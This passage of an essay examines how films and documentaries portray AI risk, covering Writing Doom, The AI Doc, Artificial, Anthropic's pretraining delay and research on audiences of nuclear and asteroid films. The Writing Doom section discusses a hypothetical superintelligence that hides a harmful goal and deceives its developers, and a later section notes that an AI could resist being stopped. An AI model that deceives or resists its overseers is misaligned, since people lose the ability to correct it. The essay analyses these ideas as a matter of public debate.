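Shepherd made *Writing Doom* for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. According to the contest page, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), nine judges considered more than 180 entries, and the organizers added a $20,000 grand prize especially for her film. The brief asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity, so a film concluding that it posed no threat was unlikely to win.

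The brief also includes the claim that humanity "should expect to lose control by default" if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way. Max says nearly the same thing. Shepherd recalled that her second adviser questioned a line she had pasted from the contest page, and that she kept it and thought he should take it up with the Institute. She didn't identify the line, but the one about losing control is a likely candidate.

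All the doubters in the film are amateurs. When the interviewer asked about adding a machine-learning expert who disagreed with Max, Shepherd said that a short film has limited room and that plenty of people already say everything will be fine. She said she would have been tempted to add arguments she thought weak for balance, and some viewers might then have sided with the other expert. She conceded that including the disagreement would have been intellectually honest in some ways, but she had to choose a direction to explore what she wanted to say.

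She was uneasy about it. She told the Future of Life Institute that a filmmaker can make as good a film from a bad intellectual position as from a good one, and often a better one, because the truth tends to be complicated. She knew she could have made another film in which AI risk didn't matter, and even a film she believed in felt a bit like propaganda. Her preparation strengthens the worry, because she rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror slowly persuades the other eleven. Anyone who knows that film will expect the lone dissenter to be right.

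A well-informed skeptic would probably have refused to play Jerry's game. When it starts, the machine already exists, wants something harmful, has successfully hidden this and can outthink everyone. No move can work against an opponent defined that way, which is why one of the writers complains about the "smartass" card. The skeptic would ask how the machine got there, because developers build many models of gradually increasing ability, and one that tries to deceive them and fails should appear before one that does it perfectly. They would catch it, learn from it and use other AIs to check its successors. On this view, Max is wrong to claim that people get only one chance.

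The skeptic could also question where the bad goal comes from. Max says that a chatbot "actually wants" to predict the next word, because developers trained it to. But Gail's point about condoms was that people don't want what evolution selected them for. If training works like evolution, nobody can infer a machine's goals from its training, and those goals might turn out harmless or even kind. Max partly admits this when he says that some of the best counterarguments hold that researchers misunderstand how goals form, and that they know very little about what goes on inside these systems.

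The answers to the skeptic show that disaster is possible, but not that it would happen by default. Developers who keep correcting machines that deceive clumsily may end up with one that is better at hiding, and rivalry may push a company to continue after a warning. Not knowing a machine's goals is also a poor reason to give it control of the power grid. Max concedes that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that maybe disaster won't happen. Shepherd added this doubt because an adviser told her to. She thinks that even a 10 percent chance would justify far more work on the problem. *Writing Doom* makes a better case for that view than for Max's comparison with Stockfish, in which defeat is practically certain.

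### Half a million views

*Writing Doom* appeared on YouTube on October 24, 2024. In a comment on Abramovitch and Austin's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), William Kiely gave its view count as 507,000 by the middle of September 2025. That is a lot for a short film of people talking around a table. Shepherd has known filmmakers whose shorts got 12 views. But Kiely guessed that the average viewer watched only a third of the film, or nine minutes, and view counts don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

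The viewers who left comments were enthusiastic. A post on a programmer's personal blog, also titled *Writing Doom* (Pluimers, 2025), quotes some of them. One had worked on machine learning since long before chatbots and was delighted to see the arguments made with wit. Another was studying the field, and a third recommended Bostrom's book. Shepherd wanted to reach newcomers, and these viewers already knew something about the subject, but the comments a programmer chose to quote may not be typical.

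One commenter rewrote the scene in which Max can't say how the machine would kill everyone. In the new version, Max writes down a plan and shows it only to Gail, who is horrified and says that nobody could stop it. Max then challenges Jerry to prevent the plan without knowing what it is. The new scene cleverly answers the complaint about the smartass card, but it has the same flaw, because the commenter decides what Gail thinks of the plan.

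Shepherd later had doubts about the film's effect on people it did convince. In *Seat at the Table*, a forum post announcing her next short film, she wrote that AI stories, "including mine", tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". She also said it is always hard to gauge how a film affects its audience, and asked readers to show the new one to friends and report back. For the project after that, she planned to try "making prevention sexy", which is roughly the job Jerry's writers have just taken on when *Writing Doom* ends.

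## The AI Doc and Artificial: films about the companies, with no machine to defeat

The writers in *Writing Doom* decide to make a season about companies and governments racing to build a dangerous AI, rather than about the AI itself. Two films from 2026 take up the same subject through real people. In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, Roher questions people who build AI and people who fear it. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is a drama about the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Neither is a rogue-AI film in the usual sense, because the danger comes from what the builders may do next, and nobody can end it by shutting down a machine.

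### An expectant father asks the experts

Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. DiCristino (2026), in *THE AI DOC*, describes him first asking each interviewee what artificial intelligence is. The interviewees include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic; and Yoshua Bengio. DiCristino admits to not knowing who most of them were, and much of the audience probably didn't know either.

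The film moves from alarm to optimism and ends between the two. Screen Daily reports that about halfway through, Roher's parents ask what he is working on, and he says, "We're making a movie about the end of the world." Other interviewees promise him a near-utopia. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* sums up the testimony as predicting doom, salvation or both, with everyone convinced they are right and nobody knowing which it will be. Roher's own answer is "apocaloptimist", a word in the film's full title that Defacto Film Reviews explains as a blend of "apocalypse" and "optimism".

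The problem in *The AI Doc* is that a small number of people are making something very powerful and disagree about whether it will save everyone or ruin them. Skynet's intentions, by contrast, are clear almost as soon as it becomes self-aware.

*The AI Doc* ends mainly by asking its audience to pay attention. FLIFF, a cinema, calls the film "an inspiring call to attention" on its page and adds that the future is not automatic. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* says the best thing about the film is that it tries to start a conversation more than to draw conclusions, and asks why people aren't talking more about AI if there is even a chance of disaster. A viewer can do that by bringing up AI at dinner, so this aim is easier to achieve than a change in the law.

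Critics disagreed about how frightening *The AI Doc* was. DiCristino's review said the end is extremely nigh, while Killer Movie Reviews recalled the old fear of machines in *Colossus* and recommended the new film as a "tonic". They also disagreed about its quality. Book and Film Globe gave it four stars out of five and called it delightful, if cloying, while Screen Daily was disappointed by its attempt to make the subject personal. Sarah G Vincent Views described losing interest before the forty-minute mark but still gave the film a barely positive verdict. Nonfics argued that the film isn't really about AI and could have been about any alarming issue.

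Reviewers skeptical of the technology wanted a more rigorous film. FilmSpeak's review, *‘The AI Doc’*, opens by attributing to snake-oil salesmen the claim that AI is here to stay, notes that most AI companies are losing money, and finds that Roher and Tyrell don't go deep enough. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* complains that the film puts anxiety ahead of technical rigor, and instead recommends a history of OpenAI by Karen Hao, one of the interviewees. After a screening at Dartmouth College in May, a panel turned the discussion away from predictions of superintelligence. According to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026), the panel's main point was that we need to think about how society builds and regulates AI, and who benefits.

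A worried viewer could object to the balance from the other side. If one engineer says a bridge has a 20 percent chance of collapsing and another says it will be wonderful for local business, they aren't disagreeing, and drivers should act on the first engineer's warning. Giving the two equal time makes the question look like a matter of temperament. Roher's mixed conclusion is defensible as a forecast, because both outcomes are possible, but it can sound as though hope and fear cancel out.

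### The board pulls the plug on Altman

*Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on October 5, 2026, and opens in American cinemas on December 25. The only public responses so far are reviews and reactions from festivalgoers.

Simon Rich's script begins in Toronto in 2003, when a 17-year-old prodigy named Ilya Sutskever walks into the office of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* gives the fullest account of what follows. Sutskever is sure he will live to see artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people across all kinds of mental work, and that it will transform medicine and science. His research with Hinton takes them to Google, but he needs far more money and data. Despite Hinton's reservations, he joins Altman and Elon Musk in founding OpenAI as a nonprofit, which is supposed to protect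 its mission from greed. Musk leaves because progress is slow and competitors may get there first.

Sutskever realizes too late that Altman is gathering power, cashing in on ChatGPT and ignoring warning signs. In 2023 he persuades the board to fire Altman for deceptive and dangerous practices and to put Mira Murati, a senior colleague, in charge. But Altman returns and defeats the people who removed him, a comeback The Daily Beast calls "depressingly inevitable".

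The firing is the closest the story comes to shutting down the machine, and Altman's charm was not the only reason it failed. In the real dispute, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If they had gone, their know-how would have moved to a company with plenty of computers, and the board would have had almost no staff. Even if the staff had stayed and accepted Murati, Google and Anthropic would still have been building rival models.

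Sutskever also wants the machine as much as anyone. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* describes him as so sure AI can end hunger and disease that he resists a slower timetable, and he changes his mind only after seeing what the race to be first does to his partners. In real life, the film's hero now competes with its villain, because Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a superintelligence.

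If the four kinds of ending applied to a film with no rogue machine, this film's ending would be unresolved. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, writes that the film predicts neither utopia nor dystopia and makes a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting agendas are shaping how AI arrives. Rich told the festival audience that he had worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him about it, so he presumably hoped to pass on some of that worry.

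Most early reviews of *Artificial* are admiring. Cheshire thought it might be the most important dramatic film of the year, partly because a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic had warned a month earlier that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it both despairing and exhilarating. Filmweb's *Pierwsze reakcje na "Artificial" Luki Guadagnino* (2026) collected first reactions, including one from a critic who called the film's vision as scary as *Colossus*, although nobody in *Artificial* gives a machine control of missiles. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) gave it a B.

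### From Amazon to Neon

Amazon MGM produced *Artificial* but decided not to release the finished film. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, puts its cost at $40 million. Amazon dropped it in June, according to AInauten's *Andrew Garfield takes on Sam Altman in creepy first teaser for Artificial*, and the independent distributor Neon later took it on.

Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* quotes the company's brief public explanation, from a spokesperson who told *Variety* that the film would be "better served" by a different studio. An unnamed source told *Variety* that the portraits of Altman and Musk had put the studio off. Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI earlier in the year, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had invited Altman to his wedding.

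The investment makes the source's explanation plausible, but Esquire Singapore reports that Netflix, Focus Features and A24 also turned the film down, and they don't have Amazon's stake in OpenAI. Focus had released *The AI Doc* in March, so it was evidently willing to handle the subject. Some of these companies may have doubted that a $40 million film about a boardroom would make its money back.

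Executives wanted a happier ending for *The Terminator*, but none of the reports about Amazon mentions a request to change the ending of *Artificial*. The reports concern whom the film portrays. Cyberdyne is fictional, so a film about it can't embarrass a studio's business partner. If studios own shares in AI companies or sell them computing power, they may find it easier to release films about invented killer robots than accurate films about who builds the real systems.

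### What a six-week delay buys

Amodei is interviewed in *The AI Doc* and is one of the people Guadagnino satirizes in *Artificial*. On November 30, 2026, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Characters in AI films usually plead for this kind of announcement. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data.

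Amodei wanted the time mainly for the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). No incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, with more than 100 other employees following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

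A day later, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published its estimate of the effect. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that, according to the project's modeling, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

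The six-week delay amounts to only a few days because it applies to one training run, while research continues. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments and use their existing models to write code. When the big run starts in January, they can apply whatever they have learned since November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

A shorter wait can cause a longer delay if the company repeats it. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this while AI was speeding up AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in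 *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that even a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

All of these numbers come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also measure only time, so they would not show the benefit if the extra six weeks of security work stopped somebody from stealing the weights. Outsiders also can't easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Its author still believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

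Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", which is compatible with Lifland's estimate because they are measuring different things. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead by waiting six weeks. But when somebody builds a dangerous model depends on the know-how, the computers and the other companies, and the delay barely affects these. Amodei hopes to use the time to work on the fourth underlying condition, the lack of a way to make such a machine safe. Lifland doubts that even another year or two would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence.

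Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of competition with China, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland concludes from the same rivalry that an international agreement is probably necessary, because he thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States has some room to act alone in the meantime, perhaps more than people in the race tend to assume. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies would have less to copy.

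### Would a better boss help?

These films are clearly better explanations than most rogue-AI films. Unlike the disaster films Sontag criticized, *Artificial* has no invader to take the blame. Its characters decide to build the machine, raise the money and ignore their doubts, for reasons the audience can follow. TheWrap wrote that this made the fear more tangible than an abstract doomsday. It also praised Rich for carefully showing the good intentions behind the project. This matters because a viewer who expects the danger to come from wicked people may not notice it coming from Sutskever.

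But *Artificial* makes Altman a very effective villain. The A.V. Club compares Andrew Garfield's Altman to a manipulative Bond villain, the kind Bond beats at the end of the film, and The Daily Beast calls the character a liar who cares only about his own survival. An audience that blames the danger on Altman's character may conclude that OpenAI needs a more honest chief executive, much as the audience of *Eagle Eye* may conclude that the Pentagon needed to smash one computer. The Daily Beast also objects that the film's attack on greedy, narcissistic men is too familiar to show anyone anything new.

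Anthropic is a useful test of that conclusion, because its chief executive says publicly that AI is dangerous and has made some sacrifice to slow down, yet he continues to compete. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explained why this could be rational. Suppose a leader thinks things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if his own company builds the most powerful AI, but only 60 percent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem to him to make a good outcome less likely. If the leaders of all the companies reason this way, none of them stops, even if none is a villain.

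In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that races in order to set a good example also makes its rivals race harder. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. The same criticism would apply to anyone in Amodei's job.

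Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough and wants Congress to set rules for every company. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Altman is harder to cast as the villain of this argument than Guadagnino's film suggests. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. They may not mean it, and a proposal is much easier to make than a delay.

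The character of the people in charge still matters. A different chief executive might not have delayed the training run at all, and security at a company that holds dangerous weights depends on someone being willing to pay for it. *Artificial* can reasonably spend two decades of story on such people, but replacing them would not be enough. *The AI Doc* is less likely to leave viewers thinking it would, because Roher lets rival builders and their critics speak for themselves and doesn't settle on a culprit. That also makes the film less dramatic, which may be why some reviewers found it unfocused or shallow.

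After seeing *Artificial*, Cheshire asked whether we really want the planet's future in Altman's hands. A viewer who answers no has a reason to support either replacing him or passing a law that binds all the companies. Replacing him would make a better final scene, but it would leave the future in the hands of his successor and of competitors a few months behind.

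## Nuclear and asteroid films: what followed when there was a rescue and when there was none

There is little evidence about viewers of AI films, but researchers have studied films about other catastrophes for much longer. They know most about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war with no rescue, because dozens of teams questioned people about it, and some teams did so both before and after the broadcast.

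### The Day After

About 100 million of the roughly 234 million people in the United States watched *The Day After* on ABC on November 20, 1983, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023). The film follows farmers, doctors, students and airmen around Kansas City as a crisis in Germany turns into a nuclear war. Most of those who survive the explosions die of radiation sickness. In the last scene, a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him. A closing text warns that a real attack would probably be worse and expresses hope that nations will find a way to avert one, but doesn't suggest how.

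Both sides of the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to change people's minds. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, organized viewing parties and sent out discussion kits. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for the cause. Conservatives feared the film would cause panic. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it would leave people feeling hopeless and that it ignored the more important question of how to prevent a war. His complaint resembles the objection that open endings make viewers resigned. Volunteers staffed hotlines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

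### Worry rose, but opinions stayed put

*The Day After* upset people, at least for an evening. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave questionnaires to 37 people who watched it in a church, a medical school classroom or their own homes. Their average score on a standard anxiety scale, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 41 just before the film to 55 just after it. Depression and hostility also rose. Nineteen of them filled in the forms again three days later, and their scores were roughly back where they had started. Daniel and colleagues compare their results with an older experiment, in which a film of accidents in a woodworking shop made students about as anxious as *The Day After* made its viewers.

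The participants were volunteers, and about a third of them already belonged to groups that raised awareness of nuclear war, so they aren't representative of the 100 million viewers.

Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, used a better design. They gave 370 university students an 18-question survey eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it. They didn't tell the students what the study was about, and they asked who had watched the film only after the second survey. The viewers had become more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of how harmful it would be, while the other students had not. But the viewers' attitudes toward arms control hadn't changed. Nelson and Slem thought this was because those attitudes also depended on beliefs the film didn't address, such as what the Soviet Union wanted.

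Other researchers found the same thing. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the studies and concluded that the film mainly made people think more about nuclear war, an effect that faded after several weeks. Viewers also expected a bleaker aftermath, with less food, less medical care and a smaller chance of surviving. Yet more than a dozen studies found no change in what people wanted the government to do. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze, so there was little room for support to grow.

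### Did viewers still think war could be prevented?

The most useful measure for the question about AI films is political efficacy, here meaning people's belief that they can help prevent a war. The two main surveys of it had conflicting results.

Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports telephone interviews with 510 people nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began, and with another 418 after it ended. Respondents' sense of efficacy didn't change noticeably, and neither did their views on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one clear change favored Ronald Reagan. Asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, nearly 47 percent refused to choose before the film and 58 percent refused after it. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the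 day after*, the published version of the survey, call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. A survey with many questions will sometimes show a change by chance, but 11 points is fairly large. At the very least, a film in which the government fails to prevent nuclear war didn't turn its audience against the president.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) got a different result from a household survey, reported in *Fallout From The Day After*. They questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. On average, people came to have less faith that their own actions could help prevent a war. They also thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer of them wanted to. Schofield and Pavelchak describe these reactions as depressive. But people were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, and the increase was greatest among those who had seen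 the film.

The timing may explain the disagreement. Adams could detect only changes that appeared within a few hours, before people had discussed the film with anyone. Schofield and Pavelchak allowed more time for the film to have an effect, and returning to the same people makes small changes easier to detect. But the longer interval also meant that news could affect their results. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, which could have weakened people's belief that war was preventable.

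Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who hadn't watched the film. They plausibly attribute this to the enormous publicity around it, but the walkout would have affected nonviewers too. The evidence that the film itself lowered efficacy is therefore weak. There is somewhat better evidence that it raised intentions, because those changed more among viewers.

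Even that comparison has a problem, because people chose whether to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. They may have been readier to act even before the film. The thesis found no effect of watching it.

*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) predicted that viewers would intend to do less about the nuclear threat, because the film would frighten them without giving them a clear way to remove it. The study questioned 63 undergraduates before and after they saw the film, along with 316 students who hadn't seen it. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while nonviewers, strangely, became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Schofield and Pavelchak's survey suggests the opposite of the predicted effect on intentions.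 Fear may also affect people differently. A separate experiment in the Connecticut thesis found that frightening messages made women more active on nuclear arms and men less active.

Viewers' actions were more modest than their intentions. Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but the studies Fiske reviewed found no surge of protest. Some viewers called an antinuclear phone line or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information.

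### Preventing a war and surviving one

Fiske also compared two small groups who did much more than ask for information. Antinuclear activists tended to believe that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, believed the reverse. Most Americans belonged to neither group, and about 70 percent rated their own chances of surviving as poor.

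This distinction is useful for thinking about rogue-AI films because a victory ending usually encourages the survivalist's kind of confidence. In *I, Robot* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the machine attacks and people get through the disaster. A viewer who took either film to heart might expect humanity to come out all right without expecting anybody to stop the machine from being built. If nuclear war is any guide, political action goes with the belief that people can prevent the disaster. Fiske's comparison can't show that this belief caused the action, though, since people who campaign may come to believe in campaigning.

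*The Day After* directly challenged survivalists' confidence that they could live through a nuclear war. Officials in Reagan's administration had been telling the public that such a war was survivable, and one said everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to go around. The film left viewers more pessimistic about surviving. It hardly addressed whether they could prevent a war, which may be why the surveys found so little agreement about prevention.

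### What Reagan took from it

Reagan saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast, against his chief of staff's advice, and wrote in his diary that it depressed him. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that fall, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

The diary doesn't support quite so much. In the entry, which Mental Floss quotes, Reagan responded to the film by writing that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Two days after the broadcast he said publicly that people had learned nothing new from the film. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and notes that he went ahead with putting new missiles in Europe. Other events that fall were frightening too. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in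 September, and in November they came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a first strike. If Reagan did change course, it would be hard to tell how much the film contributed.

According to Overpeck, Reagan also wanted faster research on the missile defense he had called for in March, which he considered the best hope of preventing a war. So although an ending without a rescue depressed him, he seems to have still believed that technology could provide one.

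### Two asteroid films and a budget

*Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both released in 1998, end with people blowing up the main threat. In *Deep Impact*, a comet fragment hits the Atlantic and floods the coast, but astronauts sacrifice themselves to blow up the larger part. In *Armageddon*, oil drillers bury a nuclear bomb inside an asteroid, and one of them stays behind to set it off.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, has suggested that these films helped. The pseudonymous writer skluug quotes him in a forum post that argues AI advocates should stop disowning *The Terminator*. Ord says people first saw a comet hit Jupiter, then the two films "made quite a splash in the public consciousness", and this "coincided with getting the support" for asteroid defense. skluug cites this as an example of how powerfully fiction can raise interest in an issue, which is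 a stronger claim than Ord's "coincided".

The dates fit Ord's version better than skluug's. The comet hit Jupiter in July 1994, and that month a U.S. House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids that come near Earth. On May 21, 1998, thirteen days after *Deep Impact* opened, NASA told Congress it was committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer within ten years. Publicity for the films may have made the commitment easier to announce, but the plan was years old by then. There had also been a real scare that March, when astronomers said an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028 and withdrew the warning the next day.

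NASA's spending on the search rose later still, from only about $4 million a year in 2009 to about $40 million in 2014. In February 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. A pair of films from 1998 can't explain much of the increase in spending. The comet of 1994 may even have prompted both the films and the policy, which would mean the films accompanied the policy without causing it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* credits the tracking of asteroids to far-sighted policymakers and scientists who campaigned for it.

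The asteroid films are better evidence for a narrower claim, that two very popular rescues didn't visibly make people complacent. Undark's *It's not sci-fi* reports that funding for planetary defense has long had strong bipartisan support. In a 2018 survey, Americans ranked it as their second-highest priority in space, even though they think an impact is very unlikely. By 2022 NASA had crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its course.

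One reason may be that the rescue on screen looked like a program the government could pay for. A mission can't stop an asteroid that nobody has detected, so a viewer who enjoyed *Armageddon* had a reason to want more telescopes. Kirby's "WarGames Effect" is supposed to work this way. The rescues in AI films seldom resemble a program that could be funded. A kill code typed in the last five minutes doesn't correspond to anything taxpayers could support in advance, or at least the films don't show what that would be.

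### A rescue called off, and one that misses

In *Don't Look Up* (2021) the comet hits and nearly everybody dies, although a rescue was available. Two astronomers find the comet six months before impact. The president eventually launches a mission to deflect it, then calls the spacecraft back because a technology billionaire wants to mine the comet for valuable minerals, and his plan fails. Adam McKay, the director, meant the comet to stand for climate change, and he blamed people who preferred money and votes to a solution they already had.

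*Don't Look Up* ends badly in a different way from *Colossus*, where people try everything they can think of and the machine is too strong. A viewer of *Don't Look Up* could conclude that the problem can be solved and get angry at the people preventing it, or could conclude that such people will always prevent it. There is much less evidence about its audience than about the audience of *The Day After*. Netflix counted 152 million hours of viewing in one week, a record at the time, but that figure doesn't show whether viewers felt angry or resigned.

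In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, and the American interceptors fail to bring it down. The film shows the same few minutes three times, from different offices, and ends before the audience learns what the president orders or whether the warhead explodes.

Bloomberg obtained an internal Missile Defense Agency memo, dated October 16, 2025, meant to prepare staff for questions about the film. In the film, officials put the chance of an interception at 61 percent. In the memo, the agency objected that this figure came from older prototypes and that the current interceptors had succeeded in every test for more than a decade. Noah Oppenheim, who wrote the film, stood by the figure. The tests were also scheduled, which makes interception much easier than in a surprise attack.

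The agency's complaint was about the odds of a rescue, a more technical version of Gergen's complaint from 1983. It suggests that officials, at least, think endings matter. The memo contains no evidence about viewers, and the argument over percentages rather misses the point of the title, which compares the world to a house packed with explosives. Even if the interceptor had hit and Chicago had survived, every country with nuclear weapons would still have had them.

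### Which danger is more like AI?

AI resembles the nuclear danger more closely than the asteroid one because people build it and could build more after one system is stopped. An AI that learned of a plan to stop it might also respond, as Colossus does, whereas an asteroid follows a path that is predictable for decades and can't react to a mission to deflect it. Astronomers have now found about 95 percent of the asteroids between one and ten kilometers wide, and they won't need to repeat that work. To make the comet resemble a political problem, McKay had to add a billionaire who wanted it. Ord wasn't optimistic that the success with asteroids would carry over to other catastrophic risks.

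Nuclear weapons, by contrast, remain after a war is averted. When Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided in September 1983 that a Soviet warning of incoming missiles was false, the crisis ended as *WarGames* does, without a war, but both sides still had their arsenals. The know-how, the rivalry and the factories also survived, as they would after the defeat of a single dangerous AI.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is far from perfect, and the differences mostly make AI the harder problem. A warhead has no goals and can't pretend to be harmless, and a government can count its rival's missile silos from space. Few people would notice if half the world's warheads disappeared, but more than a billion people use AI and many would object to losing it.

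Audiences' prior beliefs also affect how far the 1983 surveys apply to films about AI. By 1983 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for nearly forty years. They had settled opinions about them, had seen photographs of Hiroshima and mostly did not expect to survive a nuclear war, so *The Day After* largely showed them what they already believed. Fewer people have a settled view of what would happen if an AI turned on its builders, and they have no comparable event to check a film against. A film about AI may therefore change its audience's expectations more, whether or not it ends with a rescue.

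## Does watching fiction teach people to expect a rescue?

The studies of *The Day After* measured the effect of seeing one film once, but the worry about victory endings is mostly about seeing many of them. Two theories from media research describe how repeatedly seeing the same kind of ending could shape what people expect. Researchers have tested parts of these theories, though few of the tests concerned AI.

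### Why the villain loses

Disposition theory is an account of why viewers enjoy some endings more than others. Viewers come to like or dislike characters by judging what they do. They hope to see the characters they like rewarded and the ones they dislike punished, and they enjoy the story most when this happens. Studios want to please audiences, so they make a lot of stories that end this way.

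The theory also allows the hero to be a machine. The young audience that Brians saw cheering for the Terminator would presumably have enjoyed a version in which it killed Sarah Connor. But most rogue-AI films give the audience a likable person to follow and a machine that murders people, so viewers will almost certainly prefer an ending in which the person wins.

Cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television over many years come to think the real world resembles the one on the screen. Its best-known application is to violence. Television shows far more crime than most viewers ever encounter, and heavy viewers are more likely to believe that the world is mean and dangerous.

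If people like just endings, fiction will contain a lot of them, and by the logic of cultivation theory, people who watch a lot of fiction may start to think that people generally get what they deserve, which psychologists call a just-world belief. Rubin and Peplau (1975), in *Who Believes in a Just World?*, report that people with this belief are more likely than others to admire the fortunate and to think badly of victims. Someone who decides that a victim must have done something wrong can go on believing that the world is fair.

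### Appel's two surveys

The psychologist Markus Appel argues in *Fictional Narratives Cultivate Just-World Beliefs* (2008) that fictional stories usually end by tying up their plots and restoring balance and, ultimately, justice. He looked for a link between fiction and belief in a just world in two surveys, one of 128 people in Germany and one of 387 in Austria. According to OnFiction, a blog on the psychology of fiction, participants reported how many hours a day they watched each of 19 genres, four of which were fiction: feature films, crime dramas, soap operas, and other series.

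Appel measured just-world belief with six statements. They covered the ideas that justice triumphs over injustice, that victims of injustice receive compensation, and that injustice is the exception at work, in the family and in politics.

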